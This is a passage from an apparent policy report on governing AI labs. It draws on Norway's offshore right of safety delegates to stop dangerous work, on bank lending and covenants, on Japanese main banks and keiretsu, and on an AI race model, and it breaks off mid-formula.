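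Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, makes the decision offshore. Its *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work* requires an operation to stop immediately when a safety representative demands it, unless the representative accepts another solution. Each part of an installation has its own representative, and a main representative handles hazards that affect several areas. The company must notify Havtil of every demand to stop. Havtil's guidelines warn that a mistaken stop can have serious consequences and tell representatives to follow established procedures.

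There seems to be no published count of how often representatives use the right. A low number would be hard to interpret, since managers may fix a problem to avoid a stop.

Safety representatives used this right in July 2026 in a dispute over helicopter noise. Workers had reported ringing in the ears and other symptoms after flights in the AW189, which takes staff to offshore platforms. On 6 July, the day flights were due to resume after modifications, the main safety representative at the oil company Vår Energi halted passenger transport in the helicopter. The main representative at Equinor, who knew of seven colleagues on sick leave, also ordered a stop. The companies replied that the noise was within legal limits if passengers wore double hearing protection correctly.

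Havtil (2026) explained that a safety representative can stop work if they believe there is immediate danger, but Havtil must then judge whether the danger objectively exists. It lifted the stop on Vår Energi's helicopter flights because workers could avoid the danger by asking for another type of helicopter, and it ruled that flights could resume only if workers had that choice. Havtil was still receiving arguments on 9 July, so one employee's judgement had stopped the flights for at least three days.

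The representatives at Vår Energi argued that caution should prevail while doctors were still investigating and further repairs were planned. They lost because the law requires immediate danger, and an AI researcher with a well-founded but uncertain worry would probably lose for the same reason. The dispute ended when passengers were allowed to ask for a different helicopter. That solution would not work for AI, because people cannot opt out of a cyberattack.

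The representative had also written that the stop was partly an act of solidarity with colleagues at other companies, though the safety representatives later withdrew that statement. Havtil replied that the law does not allow sympathy actions. If a representative can't stop work for the sake of another oil company's employees, the present right clearly doesn't allow stopping work to protect the general public.

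Safety representatives in Norway can stop work that puts employees in immediate danger, both in the oil industry and at workplaces such as NTNU, a research university in Trondheim. A representative at a Norwegian AI lab would have the same right. They could stop work in an overheating server room, but not the release of a model that helps someone build a weapon, because the release wouldn't put employees in immediate danger.

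### Does the Norwegian system make offshore work safer?

No study appears to isolate the effect of the right to stop work, and major accidents are too rare for comparisons between countries to settle the question. The Alexander L. Kielland disaster killed 123 people in Norway in 1980, Piper Alpha killed 167 in Britain in 1988, and Deepwater Horizon killed 11 in the United States in 2010. The Norwegian disaster isn't a fair test of the right, because the Kielland was a floating platform. According to Havtil's review of employee participation, *Tilrettelegging for arbeidstakermedvirkning og partssamarbeid i petroleumsvirksomheten* (2016), the Working Environment Act did not cover floating installations until 1993.

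The same review describes a 2014 meeting with British safety officials and representatives. British unions had a weaker role, but representatives seemed to have more status, and people saw the job as good for a career. The British authorities also put more emphasis on teaching representatives to understand risk. These are impressions from a single meeting, but they suggest that strong legal rights don't guarantee respected or well-trained representatives.

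American offshore safety rules are closer to Norway's than the countries' different types of economy would suggest. Since 2013, offshore operators in the United States have had to let any worker stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The main difference is that a person in charge on the installation decides when work can resume, while in Norway an outside authority decides. A liberal market economy can therefore adopt much of the Norwegian system by regulation.

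Norway's safety record over time isn't clear evidence either. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Document 3:6 (2018–2019)* describes a long improvement followed by serious incidents, two deaths and more injuries after 2014. In the Norwegian government's later *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel*, a working group mostly regarded safety as stable and high. Safety representatives had the right to stop work throughout this period, so something else must explain the changes.

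In practice, the representatives are weaker than the law suggests. In its 2016 review, Havtil found that companies often told representatives about decisions only after making them. Most representatives had taken the standard 40-hour course, many of them long ago, and few said they had learned to carry out a risk analysis. At some companies the role had so little status that candidates were hard to find. One main representative, who had half his working time set aside for the role, said he could have filled a full-time job "if they had used me". Havtil based the review on a limited selection of companies and did not investigate whether these weaknesses caused accidents.

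### What a stop right for AI staff would need

The law would first have to replace "immediate danger to employees" with serious danger to anyone. It couldn't require the harm to be immediate, because months may pass between a release and an attack that uses the model. A release is still urgent because it can be hard to reverse, especially if the lab publishes the model for download.

A representative would also need more specific grounds than a general worry. The law could allow a stop if the lab had skipped a test that its own safety framework requires, or if a model had crossed a danger threshold without the promised safeguards. An outsider could check either condition quickly. But a lab could write a vaguer framework to give its staff fewer grounds for a stop, so a regulator might have to set minimum tests.

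The right to halt should cover specific steps, such as a public release, wider use inside the company, or publication of the model's files. As in Norway, the representative should halt only what is necessary. For example, a lab might let a few outside testers keep using a model while it repeats a failed test.

An outside body would then have to rule by a fixed deadline, which Norwegian law doesn't set. Suppose that a mistaken stop costs $1 billion a month and has no benefit. A justified stop leads to a full month of safety work, which, with the figures used earlier, saves society $2.5 billion and costs $1 billion, for a net gain of $1.5 billion. The length of the review determines how often representatives have to be right:

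| Length of review | Cost of a mistaken stop | Share of stops that must be justified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $0.10 billion | 6% |
| 7 days | $0.23 billion | 13% |
| 30 days | $1 billion | 40% |

With a one-week review, representatives could be wrong six times out of seven and society would still benefit slightly overall. The calculation counts the lab's whole loss as a loss to society, although a rival would gain some of it. The law must also specify what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. If the release then goes ahead automatically, a slow or understaffed regulator would make the right useless.

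The reviewer needs enough expertise to assess the tests and enough independence to rule against the company. A government testing institute would be better suited to the role than a committee of the lab's own directors, with OpenAI's safety committee somewhere in between.

No employee could repay the $230 million that a mistaken one-week stop would cost, so the Norwegian immunity from liability would be essential. Under German law, an employer can't dismiss a works council member for misconduct without the consent of the council or a court, and a manager who penalises a member for council work can go to prison for up to a year. At an AI lab, protection would also have to cover shares, since a threat to cancel them could be more frightening than the loss of a salary. The law could do less to protect a representative from colleagues who blame them for a fall in the share price.

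### Objections and replies

Employers might fear that representatives would use a stop to bargain over pay or to protest against a military contract. Havtil's ruling on sympathy actions suggests allowing stops only for listed dangers and letting an outside body end those made for other reasons. Even so, a few days' delay just before a launch could give a representative considerable bargaining power. Requiring two representatives to agree would reduce this risk but also make justified stops less likely.

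Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. As with employee directors, a vote of the whole staff might not produce an expert. Researchers who work on dangerous capabilities could elect their own representative, as each area of an oil platform does. The representative could also have the right, as in Germany, to consult an expert at the company's expense. The lab would also have to share its results early. Havtil's *The safety service a weak but important role*, which summarises a study by two Norwegian research institutes, lists late involvement among the main weaknesses of the offshore system. It also reports that participation weakens along chains of contractors, so a lab that hired outsiders to test its models would need to include them.

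The right could also damage trust. *The safety representative under pressure* (Hovden, Lie and colleagues, 2007) concluded that the gap between how managers and representatives see the role could itself threaten safety. A lab's managers might respond to a stop by sharing less with the representative next time.

A milder arrangement would avoid some of these problems. Norwegian offshore operators need Havtil's consent at important stages of a project, and their applications must include a statement from the employees' representatives. A lab could attach a similar statement to the test results its board sees before a release. The statement would not itself delay the release, but the directors could not later claim they had not been told of the staff's concerns.

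Representatives might also never use a stop right. Staff at AI labs have rarely asked for later releases, and a representative with valuable shares might keep quiet. But a representative could use the right without the support of most employees. In November 2023, all but a few dozen of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Those who didn't sign would have lost any vote of the whole staff, but if the safety researchers had elected one of them as a representative with a stop right, that person could have halted a release long enough for an outsider to examine it.

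## Does bank finance make a developer more careful?

A bank that lends to an AI developer has reason to oppose a gamble that could leave the loan unpaid. But borrowing also makes shareholders more willing to gamble, because the bank would bear part of any loss. Main banks in Germany and Japan have sometimes had enough influence to replace a borrower's managers, but they have mostly used that influence when the company was short of cash. In the United States, companies with more debt tend to have more workplace injuries, and accidents become more frequent after lenders gain bargaining power.

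### Why lenders and shareholders prefer different risks

A lender gets only the agreed repayment however well the borrower does, so the bank in the earlier start-up example should refuse the loan. Shareholders keep whatever is left after the company pays its debts, and limited liability caps their losses.

In a hypothetical example devised for this report, a lab can test a new model thoroughly and earn $110 million for certain, or release it quickly and have an equal chance of earning $200 million or nothing. The table shows what each party receives on average.

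| | Careful release | Fast release |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, if the lab has no debt | $110 million | $100 million |
| Shareholders, if the lab owes $80 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| Bank that is owed $80 million | $80 million | $40 million |

Without debt, the shareholders prefer the careful release. If the lab owes $80 million, they prefer the fast one, because they keep $120 million if it succeeds and the bank bears most of the loss if it fails. The bank prefers the careful release. With these figures, the shareholders switch to preferring the fast one once the debt exceeds $20 million.

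Debt therefore adds a cautious lender but makes the owners less cautious, so its effect depends on who decides. A bank that expects the shareholders to choose the fast release will ask for $160 million in repayment, because it will be repaid only half the time. That leaves the shareholders with $20 million on average. If they could bind themselves to the careful release, they would repay $80 million and keep $30 million, so they gain from a promise that the bank can enforce. Loan contracts contain such promises, called covenants. Many are financial, such as keeping the company's net worth above a certain level. If the company breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment, and can use that threat to change how the company is run.

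A bank may also oppose a gamble that is good for the company. Suppose the fast release earns $300 million if it succeeds, or $150 million on average. The bank still receives an average of $40 million from the fast release and $80 million from the careful one. It would need to own half of the lab's shares before it preferred the fast release, and Japanese law has limited banks to 5% of a company since 1987. Morck and Yeung (2006), in *Purifying Japan's Banks*, similarly conclude from a model and company data that Japanese banks' interests are closer to a creditor's than an owner's, even though they own shares in their borrowers.

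The bank is cautious only about dangers to its loan. Suppose the fast release were sure to earn $130 million but carried a 1% risk of a cyberattack that would cost strangers $50 billion. If the lab did not have to compensate them, the bank would get its $80 million either way and have no reason to object. If the victims could sue the lab into bankruptcy, the bank's expected loss would be at most 1% of $80 million, or $0.8 million, while the expected harm to strangers would be $500 million. The bank might lose even less, because a lender with a claim on particular assets usually gets paid from them before accident victims do. In the delay rule, giving this bank a say would raise the private share of harm by less than 0.2 percentage points.

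### How main banks watch over their borrowers

A Japanese main bank can influence a company by lending it money, owning its shares and placing directors on its board, according to McGuire (2009), in *Bank ties and firm performance in Japan*. Hoshi, Kashyap and Scharfstein (1990), in *The role of banks in reducing the costs of financial distress*, report that the largest lender was also one of the five largest shareholders at 72% of Japanese companies. They also report that, of 1,103 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in the early 1980s, 8% had a director from their main bank and 34% had a director who used to be an executive there.

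German banks had similar ties. They owned shares, held seats on supervisory boards, and voted on behalf of customers who had deposited shares with them. But a board seat doesn't guarantee that a bank will notice a danger in time. In 1993 the German industrial group Metallgesellschaft lost more than $1 billion on oil contracts, although a Deutsche Bank executive chaired its supervisory board.

Banks normally leave a healthy borrower alone. The best-known Japanese intervention began after the 1973 oil crisis, when demand for Mazda's fuel-inefficient cars collapsed. Sumitomo Bank and its sister trust bank sent executives to sit on Mazda's board and run important divisions. Mazda recovered after the banks also lent it money on favourable terms, pressed its suppliers to lower their prices, and promoted its cars to their own employees and corporate customers.

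*Banks and Corporate Control in Japan* (Morck and Nakamura, 1999) examines what prompts a bank to intervene in a company. The study followed 383 large manufacturers from 1981 to 1987 and recorded 171 cases in which bankers joined a company's board. The table shows the estimated chance of such an appointment in a given year, for companies inside and outside the six large groups that formed around banks.

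| Cash flow and ability to pay interest, compared with the industry | Company in a bank group | Other company |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| At the edge of the weakest quarter | 15% | 7.4% |
| At the edge of the weakest tenth | 18% | 7.6% |

A poor share price mattered much less. Across all the companies, a company's fall to the edge of the weakest quarter of its industry raised the chance only from 6.3% to 6.7%. Judging by this record, a main bank would probably intervene at a lab that was running out of money but leave a profitable lab alone, even if its next model was dangerous. Bankers can see a cash shortage in the accounts and in the payments that pass through the bank. They would need different skills, and access to the lab's test results, to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

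### Did main banks make companies cautious?

*On the costs of a bank-centered financial system* (Weinstein and Yafeh, 1998) found that Japanese companies with close ties to a bank could borrow more easily when other finance was scarce, but they paid more for their capital, were no more profitable and grew no faster. Weinstein and Yafeh infer from the slow growth that banks discouraged their clients from investing in risky but profitable projects, much as the bank in the example blocks a gamble that would benefit the company.

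Slow growth is indirect evidence of caution, though. Once Japan relaxed its restrictions on bonds in the 1980s, stronger companies could borrow from investors instead, so those that stayed close to a bank may have had fewer opportunities. McGuire found a similar pattern between 2002 and 2005, when companies with strong bank ties were less profitable and paid more interest. Their share prices were no steadier than those of other companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks kept them out of risky ventures.

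There is better evidence that main banks support companies in trouble. Hoshi and colleagues studied 125 manufacturers that ran into difficulty between 1978 and 1985, meaning that their operating income covered interest payments one year but not in either of the two that followed. Over the next three years, a typical company in a group invested 46% more than a similar company outside one. Its stock of buildings and machines grew by about 11%, while the other company's shrank by about 2%. Hoshi and colleagues attribute the difference to easier negotiation. If a company owes money to many lenders, each has reason to let the others make the concessions. A main bank with a large loan gains more from a rescue and knows enough about the company to judge whether it deserves one.

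After a crash in AI shares, a bank's support could pay for a lab's safety researchers or for training larger models. The Japanese study measured investment and sales, so we can't tell from it which of these a bank would protect.

A bank's support for a company depends on whether the company belongs to the bank's group. Morck and Nakamura found that in the year after bankers joined a company's board, employment growth was 4.3 percentage points below the industry's if the company was outside the groups, and about the same as the industry's if it was inside one. They conclude that banks acted mainly as creditors towards companies outside the groups, while inside the groups they may have considered more people's interests or simply propped up weak companies.

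Propping up weak companies became a national problem in Japan in the 1990s. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that Japanese banks often lent more to their weakest borrowers, because letting them fail would have forced the banks to admit their own losses. McGuire cites an estimate that 15% of Japanese companies were receiving subsidised loans in 2002, up from 1–6% between 1981 and 1991. Some of this lending was probably sensible. *Lending to Unhealthy Firms*, by Peek and Chakraborty, points out that a company in financial trouble can still be productive, and that new loans can help it restructure.

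A failing lab with a lenient bank could be dangerous. Suppose that in the earlier example the careful release would earn only $70 million, which is less than the lab owes. The shareholders would get nothing from it, but an average of $60 million from the fast release. A bank in control would still choose the careful release, which pays it $70 million instead of $40 million. A bank that kept lending but left the owners in charge would be funding their gamble. A bank that would fail if it admitted a $10 million loss might want the gamble too.

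In *Does Relationship Banking Matter?*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2003) reject the whole account of main banks, concluding from data on about 1,000 of the largest Japanese companies from 1980 to 1994 that the stories of monitoring and rescue are "fables". They also note that nobody has ever seen a main-bank contract, so a supposed duty to rescue a client rests on unstated assumptions. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people can keep to an unwritten understanding to protect their reputation. Still, Mazda may be a poor guide to what a typical bank did.

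Main banks are also less powerful than they used to be. McGuire reports that the large Japanese banks held corporate shares worth close to 35 trillion yen in 2000 and about 15 trillion by March 2006, partly because a 2001 law limited such holdings. Hoshi, Koibuchi and Schaede find signs that Japanese main banks have been monitoring companies less. German banks sold many of their industrial holdings after a tax reform took effect in 2002. A new Japanese or German lab is therefore unlikely to have a main bank like Mazda's.

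### Debt and injuries at work

Research on workplace safety bears more directly on whether debt makes companies careful, although nearly all of it concerns American companies without a main bank. Spending on safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The same is true of much of a lab's safety work.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched official injury records from American workplaces to the accounts of 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. These comparisons follow the same workplace over time, so they aren't simply the result of dangerous industries borrowing more. Injuries were also unrelated to a company's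 future debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

But Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries, since something else may have changed at the same workplaces. So they also looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a tax break on foreign profits in 2004, the credit crisis of 2007–08, and swings in the oil price, which affected oil producers' non-oil businesses. The results broadly suggest that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers injuries by about 8% to 12%, with larger effects at companies with more debt.

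Earlier studies mostly agree. Cohn and Wardlaw cite research linking low profits to airline accidents, and high debt to product recalls and to deaths in Chinese coal mines. But a study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found fewer safety violations at American companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending without breaking any rule an inspector would notice.

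High debt can lead to injuries even if lenders have no influence, because interest payments leave less money for safety. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) tests what happens when lenders gain power. A company that falls just below the level set in a covenant is much like one that stays just above it, except that its lender can demand repayment. Among 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017, those that broke a covenant had 22% more accidents over the next four quarters, and their safety penalties rose by 83%. The effect appeared only at companies with high debt or no credit rating, and was weaker where unions were strong.

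The measure is imperfect because it counts enforcement actions by the American safety regulator. Workers who fear for their jobs may complain more often, and complaints can lead to inspections. But the result fits other research that Chatterjee and colleagues cite, which finds that companies cut their workforce by about 10% in the year after breaking a covenant, leaving the remaining staff with more work.

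This weakens the idea that a lender's caution protects other people. In the earlier example, the bank wanted the careful release because a failure would destroy the company. Most workplace injuries don't threaten a company's survival, so a worried lender may prefer that the company not spend money on preventing them. A lab's lender would probably take the same view of a danger that falls mainly on strangers.

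Coordinated economies might soften the effect. A patient main bank could give a struggling lab time instead of demanding cuts, as Japanese banks did inside their groups, and strong unions or works councils could resist the cuts that a lender wanted. But both mainly protect a company's own workers, so they might keep the safety guard on a machine more readily than a team that studies whether a model could be used to attack a power grid.

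### Making lenders pay for the harm

Banks would have reason to care about outsiders if the law made them pay for harm that their borrowers cause. The United States partly tried this with pollution. A 1980 law made the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for the clean-up, but exempted lenders that did not take part in managing the site. In 1990 an appeals court ruled in *Fleet Factors* that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough to influence how the company treated its waste. Banks protested, and in 1996 Congress restricted liability to lenders that actually take part in management.

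Rules that make lenders liable only if they take part in a borrower's decisions can encourage a bank to stay out of decisions about safety. A lender that stays out has little risk of liability, while a main bank that sends executives to run a borrower's divisions, as Sumitomo did at Mazda, could be held liable. Making lenders liable whether or not they took part would remove that incentive.

Even then, the result would depend on how much of the lab's safety work the bank can see. In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995), the economist Rohan Pitchford showed that making lenders fully liable can cause more accidents. Suppose a lab has a 5% chance of an accident, and will be worth $100 million if it avoids one and nothing if it doesn't. A bank that needs $76 million back on average will ask for $80 million, which leaves the owners with $20 million to lose in an accident. If the bank also had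 to pay $200 million to the victims, it would ask for about $90.5 million, and the owners would have only $9.5 million to lose. They would have less reason to be careful unless the bank could check their safety work and require improvements.

The bank would have far more reason to check, since an accident would now cost it about $290 million instead of $80 million. Lender liability should therefore work better with a well-informed main bank than with scattered bondholders. This may be the most promising way German or Japanese finance could make a lab safer, but it would require changing the law, and the bank would have to hire people who understand AI.

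Evidence on parent companies suggests that liability for another company's harm can change behaviour. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for pollution by its subsidiaries. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that the subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%. A parent company usually has more control over a subsidiary than a bank has over a borrower, so lender liability might have a smaller effect.

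### What a lab can offer as security

A bank usually wants a claim on something it can sell if the borrower doesn't pay. A lab's best collateral is its computers and buildings. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre (Laurent 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*), or about $60,000 a chip.

A lender that can seize the chips has to worry about what they will be worth in a few years and whether anyone else would rent them. Its loan could be fairly safe even if the borrower released a dangerous model and went bankrupt, since another developer could use the same chips. Only an accident serious enough to reduce demand for AI computing everywhere would hurt both the borrower and the value of the chips.

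A trained model makes poor collateral for a loan. It may be out of date within a year, and because its files are easy to copy, a bank that seized it could not be sure of having the only copy. If the developer failed because the model was dangerous, the bank might not be able to sell it. That risk would give a bank much more reason to ask about safety than it would have with a loan secured on chips, but it would also deter most banks from lending against a model.

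Contracts with customers can also reassure a lender, because they promise future payments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that five organisations, including ASML and the shipping company CMA CGM, agreed in August 2026 to buy several years of computing from Mistral in data centres it had not yet built. These contracts put pressure on Mistral to finish the data centres, which is different from pressure to release a model before it is safe.

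Mistral still gets much of its money from investors. In September 2026, it closed a €3 billion funding round (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). That was about four times the size of the March loan, and a lender has little influence over a developer that has plenty of other money to repay it.

The largest labs would be too big for a single main bank to finance. International banking rules generally cap a bank's lending to one borrower at 25% of the bank's core capital. A bank with $100 billion in core capital could lend a lab at most $25 billion, about a third of what Anthropic said in its prospectus it had to spend on computing within twelve months. Several banks could share the loan and let one of them monitor the lab, as Japanese banks are said to have done with their borrowers, but that bank would bear only part of the loss if it missed a problem.

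Labs can also take on fixed obligations without a bank. If a developer promises to rent computers for ten years, it has to pay whether or not its models sell, much as it would repay a loan. Its owners then have some of the same reason to gamble as the shareholders in the example. The owner of the data centre may have borrowed to build it, so a bank can depend on a lab's success without having a contract with it.

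### SoftBank's loans for OpenAI

Banks from a coordinated economy have already helped to finance an American lab. SoftBank Group has borrowed heavily to pay for its stake in OpenAI. In July 2026 it reopened talks about a $10 billion loan secured on its OpenAI shares (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). An earlier version had stalled, so SoftBank offered to guarantee repayment itself. According to Ramesh (2026), *SoftBank renews talks for $10 billion loan using OpenAI stake*, the guarantee was meant to ease lenders' worries about valuing shares in a private company.

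SoftBank signed a loan of this kind on 5 August, according to *软银集团100亿美元贷款协议* (赛道趋势合集, 2026), a column on the Chinese news portal Sina. The column lists the Japanese banks Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui among the lead lenders, along with the American firms Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Apollo. SoftBank arranged another loan in September, of $11.87 billion for two years, with commitments from about 20 banks (*Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, Business Standard, 2026).

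The lenders' caution was about getting their money back. They asked what the shares were worth and who would pay if the price fell. The guarantee gave them less reason to study OpenAI, because SoftBank would owe the money even if the shares became worthless. Divided equally, the September loan comes to about $0.6 billion a bank, which hardly justifies hiring experts to examine a lab's safety tests. The banks lent to SoftBank, so they also have no contract with OpenAI entitling them to see those tests.

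The guarantee may make SoftBank itself a little more careful. If it had pledged only the shares, it could have handed them over after a disaster and left the banks with the loss. With a guarantee it bears that loss, so it would lose more in an accident that ruins OpenAI.

The September loan's short term discourages patience, because SoftBank must repay or replace the loan in 2028. If OpenAI announced a long release delay just before then and its shares fell, SoftBank might have to borrow on worse terms or sell some of its stake. SoftBank would therefore have reason to argue for a release, although OpenAI's foundation, which appoints the directors, could ignore it.

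Unlike traditional main banks, the Japanese banks that put money into frontier AI did not get a banker on OpenAI's board or a long relationship with its managers. A closer relationship is more likely at Noetra, whose shareholders include Japan's three largest banks, but they too would have the mixed interests of a creditor that owns some shares.

### Could a loan require safety tests?

There seems to be no public example of a loan to an AI developer with conditions about model tests or releases, though such loans may exist, since loan contracts are usually confidential. In other industries, banks do set conditions to protect people outside the deal. Under the Equator Principles, a voluntary code from 2003, many large banks require environmental and social assessments before they finance big projects such as dams and mines. The code could cover a data centre's use of water and power, but it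 has no provisions on the models that run there.

Some companies have loans whose interest rate falls if they meet an environmental target. The discount is often 0.1 percentage points or less. On a $10 billion loan, a 0.1-point discount would save a lab $10 million a year. That is 1% of the $1 billion that a month's lead was worth in the earlier example, which is too little for any lab to delay a release.

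A loan covenant would be more powerful. A lab could promise to complete every test in its safety framework before a release, and the bank could demand its money back if the lab broke the promise. A lab that could not quickly replace $10 billion would take that threat seriously. The bank would not need to judge how dangerous the model was, because an outside tester could confirm that the lab had completed the tests.

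However, banks often forgive a broken covenant. Chatterjee and colleagues report that about 40% of companies with debt break a financial covenant at some point, usually without going bankrupt, and that lenders' responses range from a free waiver to refusing any more credit. If a lab skipped a test its loan required but its profits looked secure, an ordinary bank would gain little by demanding repayment and might waive the breach for a fee. A lab that disliked a testing condition could also borrow from someone else or sell shares.

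A public lender might be firmer, because it can have aims other than repayment. Germany's state-owned development bank KfW, for example, could require safety tests for a cheap loan and refuse to waive them. This would work with a developer such as Mistral or Noetra, which needs money that private investors may not provide. It would have much less effect on Anthropic or OpenAI while investors are eager to buy their shares.

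## Would shareholdings between companies weaken the race?

A lab that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival gets ahead, so shareholdings between AI companies could make each of them more willing to wait. In the earlier example, though, a lab would have to own more than half of its rival to have this effect, and Japanese companies usually held only a small part of one another. Japanese corporate groups also mostly linked companies in different industries. American AI companies have closer ties to their competitors, because several cloud providers build their own models, own shares in other labs and rent computers to them.

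### Two kinds of keiretsu

Japan's six big bank-centred groups, which included Mitsubishi, Mitsui and Sumitomo, brought together companies of similar standing from many industries. A supplier group forms around one large manufacturer, such as Toyota, and includes the companies that make its parts or sell its cars.

The bank-centred groups grew out of a defence against takeovers. After the Second World War, the American occupation authorities broke up Japan's family-owned conglomerates and spread their shares widely. *Whither the Keiretsu, Japan's Business Networks?* (Lincoln and Shimotani, 2009) describes how hostile bidders then took over several companies and former members of the conglomerates bought shares in one another to keep bidders out. Each stake was usually small, but together they were enough to block a takeover.

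Mitsubishi and Sumitomo, the most tightly knit groups, each aimed to have one large company in every major industry, so direct competitors mostly belonged to different groups. People drank Kirin beer at Mitsubishi gatherings and Asahi at Sumitomo ones. If the groups had built AI labs in the same way, a Mitsubishi lab would have raced against a Sumitomo lab. The Mitsubishi lab's shares in a Mitsubishi shipbuilder or insurer would have paid it nothing when the Sumitomo lab took the lead.

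Supplier groups are more like the ties between a lab and its chip suppliers. Toyota demands steep price cuts from its suppliers every year, but it helps them achieve those cuts and absorbs some of the swings in demand. This help makes a supplier's business safer without reducing Toyota's competition with Nissan.

### Did group members help one another?

In 1984 the economist Iwao Nakatani proposed that a group of companies centred on a bank works like insurance: members give up some profit in good years in return for help in bad ones. Lincoln et al. (1996) found evidence for this in *Keiretsu Networks and Corporate Performance in Japan*, which followed 197 large companies over 24 years. Weak companies recovered faster if they had ties to one of the six groups, while strong group members later fell behind independent companies. The effect faded in the late 1980s. Lincoln and Shimotani think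 "tax" describes the arrangement better than "insurance", because the healthiest members paid most of the cost and were least likely to need a rescue.

Opinion of the groups changed with Japan's economy. Lincoln and Gerlach (2010), in *Intervention and Redistribution*, quote Nakatani's praise for how the groups helped Japan adapt, and a later complaint that the culture of mutual protection holds strong companies back. *Corporate Governance and Performance in Twentieth-Century Japan* similarly found that after the war, group membership steadied companies' results and raised growth at the expense of profits, but in the 1990s it no longer steadied results.

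Mutual aid has an uncertain effect on when a lab releases a model. Suppose the lab's group covered 60% of what the lab lost by waiting. In the earlier example, the delay would then cost the lab $0.4 billion and save it $0.5 billion in expected harm, so it would wait. But a group that rescues its weak members would presumably also help after an accident. If it covered 60% of that loss too, the delay would save the lab only $0.2 billion, so the lab would release the model without waiting.

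Groups sometimes intervened to protect their reputation. In 1982 the president of the department store Mitsukoshi was at the centre of a looming scandal, and a retired head of Mitsui Bank led the other directors in removing him. A group might also remove a lab's chief executive who had embarrassed it, though probably only once outsiders were about to learn of the problem.

Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer, who also reject the standard account of main banks, think the groups hardly existed. In *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2002), they call the shareholdings within the groups "trivial" and argue that economists' results depend on arbitrary lists of members. One widely used list sorts companies by their largest lender. In an earlier Japanese version (2000), they report that industrial companies held shares in few other members of their supposed group, and that banks seemed as likely to buy shares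 in borrowers outside the group as in those inside it.

Lincoln and Shimotani agree that the lists are arbitrary, but they also describe research that didn't use them. Lincoln and Gerlach grouped 257 of Japan's largest companies by their actual loans, trade, shareholdings and exchanges of directors. The clusters matched the familiar groups well in 1978 and had mostly dissolved by the late 1990s. The groups were probably real, but Miwa and Ramseyer's point about small shareholdings matters more for an AI race, because a company that owns 2% of a rival has almost as much to lose from falling behind as a company that owns none.

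### The decline of cross-shareholdings

Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Summary of 2025 Shareownership Survey* (2026) covers nearly 4,000 listed companies. The table shows who owned their shares, by market value.

| Survey year | City and regional banks | Business corporations | Foreign investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 15.7% | 30.1% | 4.7% |
| 2000 | 10.1% | 21.8% | 18.8% |
| 2010 | 4.1% | 21.2% | 26.7% |
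| 2025 (March 2026) | 1.7% | 17.7% | 34.7% |

Banks now own very few shares. Business corporations still own 17.7%, but that figure includes shares that companies have bought back from their own investors (up to 4.4 percentage points) and parent companies' stakes in their subsidiaries.

Estimates of cross-shareholding vary with the definition. Nomura's *The Great Unwind* (2026) reports a fall from 50% of the market in 1990 to 11%. Nomura's *Japan Cross-Shareholdings Enter a Dynamic New Era* (2024) gave 30.8% for March 2024, evidently on a broader measure, since nothing suggests that cross-shareholding fell 20 points in two years. Some of the decline may also reflect reclassification rather than sales. A company can reclassify a strategic holding as an ordinary investment and keep the shares, and it then has to disclose less about them.

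Several changes pushed Japanese companies to sell their shares in each other. From 2001 they had to report these shares at market value, which exposed banks' losses. Mergers also joined banks from different groups, such as Sumitomo and Mitsui. More recently, stock exchange rules and activist investors have pressed companies to justify each holding. Toyota is arranging for banks and insurers to sell about $19 billion of its shares, according to AllMind's *Activist threat pushes Japanese companies to unwind cross-shareholdings*. In 2002 the government set up a body to buy shares from banks so that their sales would not depress the market. Jiji Press' *Japan to Stop Buying Banks' Cross-Shareholdings* (2025) reported that the government would let those purchases end in March 2026.

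German companies sold their stakes in one another mostly in the 2000s. In the 1990s, the insurers Allianz and Munich Re each owned about a quarter of the other, and Deutsche Bank owned about a quarter of the carmaker Daimler-Benz. All three shareholders have since sold those stakes. Allianz and Munich Re were an exception to the Japanese pattern because they competed in some kinds of insurance, so shareholdings in coordinated economies sometimes linked rivals.

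### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivalry affects safety. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, which is partly luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

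A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. The two effects balance when

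**safety = μ ÷ (e × n)**

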